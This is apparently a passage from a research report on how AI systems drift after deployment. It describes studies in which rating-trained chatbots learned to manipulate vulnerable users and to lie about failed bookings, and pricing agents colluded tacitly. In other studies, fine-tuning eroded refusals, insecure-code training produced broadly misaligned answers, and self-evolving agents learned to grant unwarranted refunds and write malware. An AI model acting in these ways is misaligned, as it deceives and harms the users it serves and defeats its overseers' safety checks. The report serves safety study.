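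OpenAI collected the ratings, trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it and chose to release it. The weights did not go on adapting to each click that weekend. The episode was a case of periodic retraining with a bad measure, though people sometimes cite it as an example of an AI system drifting as it learned from the public. OpenAI could undo the change within days because it still had the old checkpoint, and the fault was fairly easy to see because everybody was using the same faulty version.

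### Manipulating the users who reward it

A chatbot that behaves badly with only a few people could escape notice for much longer than one that flatters everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could produce this selective behaviour.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the new version for the next batch. A company could run the same cycle with real customers. The experiment covered 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

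| Conversation | Why a bad reply could earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky first experience | The user enjoys it at first and rates later replies highly | To leave out the drawbacks |
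| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. At this stage, every simulated user rewarded it, which the researchers accept is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. Many real people would rate someone higher for talking them out of taking drugs.

The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Background descriptions made the "gameable" users seem gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for the model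 to distinguish them.

It may seem that 98% of users should outvote the other 2%. They would if the model had to treat everyone alike. Say that a good rating is worth +1 and a bad one −1, that gameable users reward only harmful replies, and that the rest reward only good ones. The average scores are then

good advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
harmful replies for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
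harmful replies for gameable users only: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00.

The third strategy gains only 0.04 over the first, but no user's rating counts against it. It is also easy to miss, because a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user (0.98^50).

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem too, because the trained models scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all.

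The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect on the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have believed that the method had worked.

Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but not reliably. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy scenario, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

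The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, which are also small by commercial standards. For evidence from people, they cite a separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes in that experiment were lower, and the models did not single out vulnerable individuals.

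Paid raters should be harder to exploit in this way than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about them. Nobody appears to have documented a commercial chatbot that learned from ratings to target its most suggestible users, so for now this remains an experimental result. But average ratings and general benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal such a chatbot.

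### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Many companies let software set their prices and judge it by profit. Profit may be exactly what the owner wants, and any harm falls on customers. If two competing programs learn that undercutting each other reduces profits, both may settle on high prices without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Suppose that two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 for one day. If tomorrow's profit counts for 95% of today's, earning 10 a day forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. If the rival responds to undercutting with two days of low prices before both return to the high price, undercutting is worth

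15 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 6 + 0.95³ × 200 ≈ 197.6,

which is less than 200. The threat of a two-day price war is enough to keep both prices high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could discover such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each price in each situation. After every round, the program updates one entry:

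new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight of the next round's profit, 0.95 in the main experiment. In the example above, a program might start by valuing undercutting at 200. With α = 0.15, one attempt followed by a price war lowers that estimate to about 199.6, and repeated attempts bring it down towards 197.6. The program gradually learns to favour the high price without being told what a price war is.

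Each simulated seller could choose from 15 prices and stored only the prices from the previous round. Its table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The sellers began by setting prices at random and did so less often over time. By the end, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. When one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level.

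High prices could mean that the programs had learned to collude or that they had failed to find the best price. To tell which, the researchers removed the conditions that make retaliation work. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits hardly mattered, the extra profit fell to 16% of the cartel's. With four sellers instead of two, however, it was still 56%.

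The strongest practical objection is how long this took. With typical settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their programs in a simulation first.

But when the researchers paired programs trained in advance with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. As the programs kept learning, the extra profit recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. This suggests that freezing such a program before it entered the market would remove much of the danger. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise describes research in which learned collusion broke down outside the environment where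 the programs had trained.

It also notes that there is no evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting enough. But other methods can collude. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports high prices from two kinds of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of a table.

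Learning programs can also raise prices by mistake. Suppose two shops' programs happen to raise prices at the same time. Neither shop loses many customers to the other. If each program ignores the other shop's price, it underestimates how many customers a higher price drives away, and raises its price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies when such errors keep prices above the competitive level. Customers pay more whether the cause is a mistake or retaliation, but an authority that looks only for retaliation would miss the mistake.

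### German petrol stations

The most important evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations that adopted the software increased their margins, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted it.

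One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. A station without competitors has nobody to coordinate with, but better forecasts of demand should help it as much as any other station. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted the software, compared with those where none had. These percentages apply to the margin, not the price at the pump, so if a station made 8 cents a litre, a 15% increase would add 1.2 cents and a 40% increase 3.2 cents. The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study. In an early version, they were 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that had both adopted.

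The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in four markers of behaviour, including how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, as expected. Some of these stations may have changed their behaviour for another reason, such as a new manager.

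Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to buy the software. The team therefore used the adoption rate across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, since head office might subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one local market. This method is sensible, but it fails if head office also changed pricing in other ways at the same time.

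Even if the software did raise margins, we don't know that learning was responsible. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. A program could do that with one fixed rule. Clark and Ershov could not observe which product each station used, and several stations in a town may have bought the same one. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. A supplier that advises every station in a town could coordinate their prices without any program discovering collusion on its own. The study is therefore good evidence about pricing software but weaker evidence about learning after deployment.

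Competition law has trouble with high prices that nobody agreed to set. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that American law generally allows such prices when independent programs reach them without communicating. The cases that have reached American courts involved alleged agreements between people, such as one in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the plan.

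### Language models that set prices

The objection about speed doesn't apply to language models, because they already have general knowledge of business and don't have to start from random prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market as Calvano's programs. Each agent received the market history for the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars.

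Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. At one price change every five minutes, reaching that point would take 25 hours instead of eight years. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When they stressed profit, the agents' total profits came close to a monopoly's. Prices were clearly lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

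The weights stayed the same and the agents adapted only through their context and notes, so using a fixed model would not have prevented the high prices. To test whether the notes mattered, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding price wars was probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned them.

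The August 2026 version of the study reports that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a different simulation, in which companies choose how much to produce, and found that language models divided the market by concentrating on different products.

Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They do not claim that any of the three has raised prices through collusion. Such collusion would be hard to detect in a real market because an airline's fares, for example, also respond to fuel costs, holidays and managers' decisions, and outsiders rarely know which fares the software set.

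## Forgetting old skills and safe behaviour

Even with accurate data and a sensible reward, training can make a system worse, because a neural network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Researchers have studied this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Whether a learning system will forget what made it safe depends largely on how well researchers can control this forgetting.

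### Two weights and two kinds of parcel

Suppose a delivery company's model has two weights. It predicts w1 days for any parcel, plus w2 extra days if the parcel is going abroad. The company first trains the model on domestic parcels, which take one day, and gets w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Then the company trains it only on parcels going abroad, which take three days.

The first prediction for a foreign parcel is 1 + 0 = 1, two days short. Both weights count equally towards that prediction, so every update raises both by the same amount, and training stops at w1 = 2 and w2 = 1. Foreign parcels correctly get three days, but domestic parcels get two instead of one. Setting w1 = 1 and w2 = 2 would have been right for both. Training did not reach those weights because the new data contained no domestic parcels to show that w1 was already correct.

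Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small neural network. They taught it 17 sums containing a one, such as 1 + 7, and then 17 sums containing a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of practice on the new sums, the network's score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. The score was 1% after ten rounds and 0% by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

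French traces the problem to the shared weights that also make neural networks useful. Because w1 applies to every parcel, the model can make a reasonable prediction about a parcel from a country it wasn't trained on. If each kind of parcel had its own weight, training on one kind would no longer disrupt predictions about the others, but it wouldn't improve them either.

### Replay, protection and extra capacity

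The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the company had included some domestic parcels, training would have arrived at weights of 1 and 2. AI companies already mix old and new data in this way, according to Transformer. But the collection of old examples grows as the system learns more. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models go through many rounds of training, which makes it harder to decide what to replay.

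A second remedy protects the weights that matter most to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation. It trains the network to minimise

L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)².

- L_new is the loss on the new task.
- w_i is the current value of weight number i, and w*_i is its value at the end of the old task.
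- F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how steeply the old task's loss would rise if that weight moved.
- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.
- Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Domestic predictions depend only on w1, so F is 1 for w1 and 0 for w2. Training then leaves w1 unchanged and raises w2 to 2, which makes both predictions correct. If both weights had the same spring (F = 1 and λ = 1, with half the squared error as the loss), training would stop at about 1.67 for w1 and 0.67 for w2. The model would then predict 1.67 days for domestic parcels and 2.33 for foreign ones, and both predictions would be wrong.

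Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a network to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Plain training destroyed the earlier skills, and penalising changes to all connections equally left too little freedom to learn the next task. When the penalty depended on each connection's estimated importance to earlier tasks, the network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play or better as one point per game. Without this protection its total stayed below one point, while the protected program learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and confirmed the benefit, but found that the method made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

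Protection is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the Atari program, because somebody has to decide which old tasks to measure F on. The Atari program had ten games to remember, but nobody could list everything a chatbot can do.

The third remedy freezes the old weights and adds new ones for the new task. Low-rank adaptation, the "sticky note" method, is the most common form. It usually causes less forgetting than changing all the weights, but Lin and colleagues point out that it has less room for new knowledge. Freezing also doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives, because the extra weights affect every answer while they are switched on, even on questions the model used to get right.

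### Adapting without labels

In most of these experiments, people supplied the correct answers. No one supplies them when fog or dust obscures the view of a camera on a car or in a factory. Researchers have therefore developed test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting its weights using only the pictures it receives.

A well-known method, Tent, trains the classifier to be more confident in whatever it already predicts. If the classifier rates a blurry photo of a dog as 55% wolf and 45% dog, the update moves it further towards wolf. The training helps as long as most of the guesses are right. Otherwise the errors reinforce themselves, and eventually the classifier gives the same few answers whatever the picture shows.

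*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how long such methods keep working. Its benchmark applies two distortions, such as noise and blur, to each photograph and slowly strengthens one while weakening the other. There were nine runs at each of three difficulty levels, and each run contained 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. The table shows average accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50.

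| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of the weights at every step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, which ignores unreliable or repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which also pulls the weights towards their original values | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

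Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at all three difficulty levels, and ETA did worse at two of them. EATA did better than no adaptation on this network, but not on every network. With a vision transformer at medium difficulty, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

Resets work well because the useful learning happens quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new distortion after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, so a reset after 64,000 images loses little and clears the accumulated errors. The older test, with 750,000 images, showed no sign of ETA's collapse. A company that tested such a system briefly could easily conclude it was safe to leave running.

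Newer methods have not removed the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran the benchmark with several of them. PALM, a method from 2025, had 1.6% accuracy at the easy level, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted network. Their own method detects when predictions bunch together on a few categories, then resets only the layers nearest the output, where the damage starts. Added to one of the better existing methods, it raised accuracy at the hard level to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets on a fixed schedule.

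Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined another popular safeguard. A "student" network learns from the predictions of a "teacher", which follows the student slowly:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights still make up 37% of this average after 1,000 steps, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher has absorbed the student's mistakes and trains the student on them. On the long benchmark, a basic version of this method scored 1.6%, against 16.8% without adaptation. When the researchers froze the teacher and let only the student learn, the score rose to 27.2%.

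Of all the experiments in this area, these most closely resemble the feared case of a system that teaches itself, because the learning is automatic and nobody checks it. They support the fear, at least for image classifiers. But the researchers distorted the photographs by computer, so we can't tell from the results how often camera systems in real use have collapsed. The successful remedies all keep a copy of the original model to return to or learn from.

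### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Late in their training, language models learn to refuse dangerous requests. Customers often train the finished model further on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this could weaken the refusals even when the examples were harmless.

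The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 5.5% of their test requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% after one pass through the data. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the figure rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, had a similar effect on both models.

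Replay helped only partly. Adding 250 examples of proper refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Larger learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse. This is a concern for online learning, which uses very small batches, though a developer could compensate with a lower learning rate.

Later research has found the same weakness in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although less than harmful data did. Its proposed method preserves the internal patterns behind refusals during training, which kept the models much safer with competitive results in mathematics. Screening the data for toxic text would not have helped, because the mathematics problems contain none. *From Parameter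 Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes this point about harmless examples in general. Instead of screening for toxic text, it tracks how far training pushes the weights in dangerous directions.

The model may still retain what it learned about which requests to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes dangerous requests to a refusal, and that this explains why refusals are easy to break and possible to recover. French described something similar in the early networks, which could often relearn "forgotten" answers very quickly. Fast recovery helps once a developer has noticed the problem, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the model before then.

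### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Narrow training can also produce new bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. They first reported the results in February 2025.

The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary. The fine-tuned model also gave what the researchers call misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

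The effect depends on how the training examples present the insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the examples presented the code as educational. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* likewise observed that it was absent when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. A plausible reading is that the model learned to act like someone who secretly harms the people asking for help, and then acted the same way elsewhere.

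The effect has also appeared in larger and newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared matched training on secure and insecure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven. A model can fail badly on one question and answer another normally, so a short safety test could miss the problem.

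*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts that other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of reward hacking. Reward hacking matters most here because a system can learn it while in use, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls. Cursor did not report any wider misbehaviour, and making a broken tool call is much milder than sabotaging a user's code.

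### What carries over to automatic learning

In all the experiments on refusals and insecure code, people chose the fine-tuning data, started the training and examined the result. The update rule is the same whoever chooses the data, so a chatbot that automatically trained on its users' harmless requests could stop refusing harmful ones for the same reason.

A common objection is that narrow datasets poorly imitate real training, which mixes many kinds of material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes this argument to Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in harmless data. It is a good reason not to read too much into the insecure-code experiments, since few companies would train a general chatbot only on insecure code. It applies less to Qi and colleagues' results, because Alpaca and Dolly already contain a wide range of ordinary requests.

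Testing is the bigger difference, because a company that fine-tunes a model can measure its refusals before release, while an online learner gets no such check. Automated tests in a fast update cycle catch a loss of safe behaviour only if they include dangerous requests as well as the product's normal work. No one appears to have measured this loss in a public chatbot that updates its own weights, so for such products the fear remains a reasonable extrapolation from laboratory results. (Some research agents do train themselves, and this report discusses their safety later.) Notes in persistent memory can't cause this kind of forgetting, because they don't change the weights.

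### Learning with less forgetting

Recent work suggests that forgetting depends heavily on how a model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training favours the successful ones. They taught a small Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and software tool use in separate experiments, and taught a robot model to pick up a can.

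Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on older tasks, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the older tasks.

The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

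KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of each answer before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The table compares two ways of becoming 99% accurate.

| Answer | Before training | Keep A and B in proportion | Copy a teacher who always says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
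| C (wrong) | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it starts from answers the model already gives. Copying the teacher also suppresses a correct answer the model already gives, and that unnecessary change can disturb other skills. KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images, and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the supervised answers in the toy experiment to keep KL as small as possible, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning did.

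This is encouraging for products such as Cursor's, which learn from their own recent outputs. But Shenfeld and colleagues used models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights and rewarded answers for being correct, and their language benchmarks did not test refusals. A model trained on thumbs-up clicks could keep all its old skills and still learn to flatter users.

Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to limit which weights change. They replaced one layer of a language model with a million small memory slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each word. When a new fact arrives, their method updates the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. Slots that help with grammar, for example, stay as they are.

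Researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on separate general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model, it still fell by 71%, so freezing gave rather little protection. With their new method, sparse memory finetuning, which updates only some of the memory slots that a fact touches, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. Catastrophic forgetting returned when they updated every slot that a fact touched, so the choice of slots was essential.

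A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to existing language models and again found minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both studies mainly taught models facts, which are easy to store in separate slots. Refusal has to work for requests on any subject, including new ones, and it is still unclear whether protecting little-used slots would preserve it.

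## Agents that change their own memory, tools or weights

In most cases so far, engineers set up a training program that updated the system. Some AI agents now do part of the updating themselves. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web or editing files. A self-evolving agent also revises itself as it works. It may write notes about what succeeded, keep tools it has built, rearrange the steps it follows, or train on exercises it has made up.

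Engineers want such agents because self-revision can improve performance a lot. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edited its own program and went from solving 17% of a sample of software problems to 53%. The weights of its language model did not change.

These agents most closely resemble the feared system that rewrites itself beyond control. So far, though, researchers have mostly found that agents can become worse at refusing harmful requests even as their work improves.

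### Four parts and an update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a set of four parts that can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W).

- M is the language model, including its weights.
- mem is the memory, such as notes and records of earlier tasks.
- T is the set of tools, which are small programs the agent can run.
- W is the workflow, the order in which the agent takes its steps, such as drafting, testing and correcting.

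After a task, the agent updates itself by the rule

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

The trajectory τ is the record of what the agent observed and did. The feedback r can be a customer's rating, a test result or the agent's own assessment of its work. The function f uses τ and r to change one or more of the four parts. When a chatbot saves a note, f changes only mem. For an online learner, f is the gradient step, which changes only the weights in M.

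Designers choose f to make the agent do well on its tasks over time. If "doing well" means solving problems or pleasing customers, nothing in the rule protects other behaviour, such as refusing to write a virus. Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when self-revision leads to harm that nobody intended. It can happen without an attacker, unlike the planting of false notes in a chatbot's memory.

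### Refusals after three rounds of coding

The largest drop in safety occurred in an agent whose weights never changed. The researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious software, such as ransomware, once without those summaries and once with them.

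Without the notes, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%). With them, it refused 87 (54.4%), and the number of successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). The other 40 requests were neither refused nor counted as successful attacks, for example because the agent wrote code that didn't work as malware.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied uncritically on past experience, but their published prompts suggest another possible cause. Without the notes, the agent was told only that it was a helpful coding assistant. With them, it was also told to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task. Because that instruction stresses completing the task, it might weaken refusals even if the notes were useless. Giving another copy of the agent the same instruction with irrelevant text in place of the notes would have separated the effect of the instruction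 from that of the notes.

### Unwanted refunds and a gunshot wound

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings even when this harms someone, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls. In one of the study's examples, a customer service agent has records in which refunds usually led to high satisfaction scores, so it offers refunds to people who have not asked for them. In another, a medical agent has records that favour calming patients, so when a user reports a gunshot wound, it offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing.

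To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. They tested seven models. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the successful pattern against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without memory, the rate was zero for every model.

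This is good evidence that a misleading history can mislead a capable model, but it doesn't show how often real histories are misleading. The researchers wrote these histories by hand instead of recording what the agents had done. The customer service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had achieved it, so a human employee given the same information might hand out refunds too.

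Forty cases are also few. If we treat them as a random sample, a rate of 60% has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077,

or about eight percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 45% or 75%. The control without memory is less impressive than it looks, because the published instructions for the judge asked whether memory had led the agent to make an inappropriate decision. If the researchers used that same question for agents with no memory, the answer could hardly be yes.

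The researchers ran a simulation in which an agent built up its own history. Language models played the customers and rated the service over 100 rounds, and the researchers tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

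One run with ten test requests at a time is weak evidence. The ratings may also have been unrealistic. In the paper's example of a rater's instructions, for a sales conversation about a drone, the agent gets a high score only if it lies about the product. Still, the simulation raises a practical problem for scheduled testing, because an agent could pass a test and then learn a bad rule from one customer the next day.

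### Self-training, tools and workflows

When agents changed their weights instead, safety declined gradually. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model invents coding puzzles, tries to solve them and trains on the results. A computer checks the solutions, so no person has to supply examples or answers. Every model the researchers tested after it was trained this way had become less safe, and in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps, safety kept falling. The puzzles contained no openly harmful material, so the decline looks like the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

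They found a similar loss of safety in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites, although its safety did not fall in every category of risk.

To study tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks a harmless archive and may write and save a tool for doing so. Later it has to unpack an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite something important. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of those failures the stored tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent left out a necessary check when using a sound tool. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and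 phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

An agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes, so the 65.5% doesn't measure how much harm comes from reusing tools. But with reuse, one mistake can affect many later tasks.

Agents were even worse at vetting other people's software. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 tampered versions, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The highest rejection rate for any model was 7.3%, and GPT-4o rejected only one version. An agent that never learns could install the same software, but a self-evolving agent may keep it permanently among its tools.

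For workflows, the team used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that solves the most programming exercises. The search began with a single step in which a model wrote an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three separate attempts and chose one. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

A rough calculation shows how such an innocent-looking change could have this effect. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always prefers a program to a refusal. The whole system then refuses only if all three attempts do:

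0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Separate attempts at the same request tend to agree with one another, so the close match is partly luck. But the researchers did find the last step choosing fuller and more harmful answers, such as a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only pretended to. The model's weights were the same throughout.

### Remedies and newer models

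Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently. For workflows and outside tools, they added an instruction to consider safety. For self-training, they gave the model a short round of extra safety training, the only remedy that changed the weights. The table shows the results. Its outside-tool figures are for Qwen3-235B, the most careful model in that test.

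| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding work | Refusals to write malicious software | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of hand-written cases | Harmful decisions, average of the models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious software | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights of a 7-billion-weight model | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
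| Tools from the internet | Tampered projects rejected | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |

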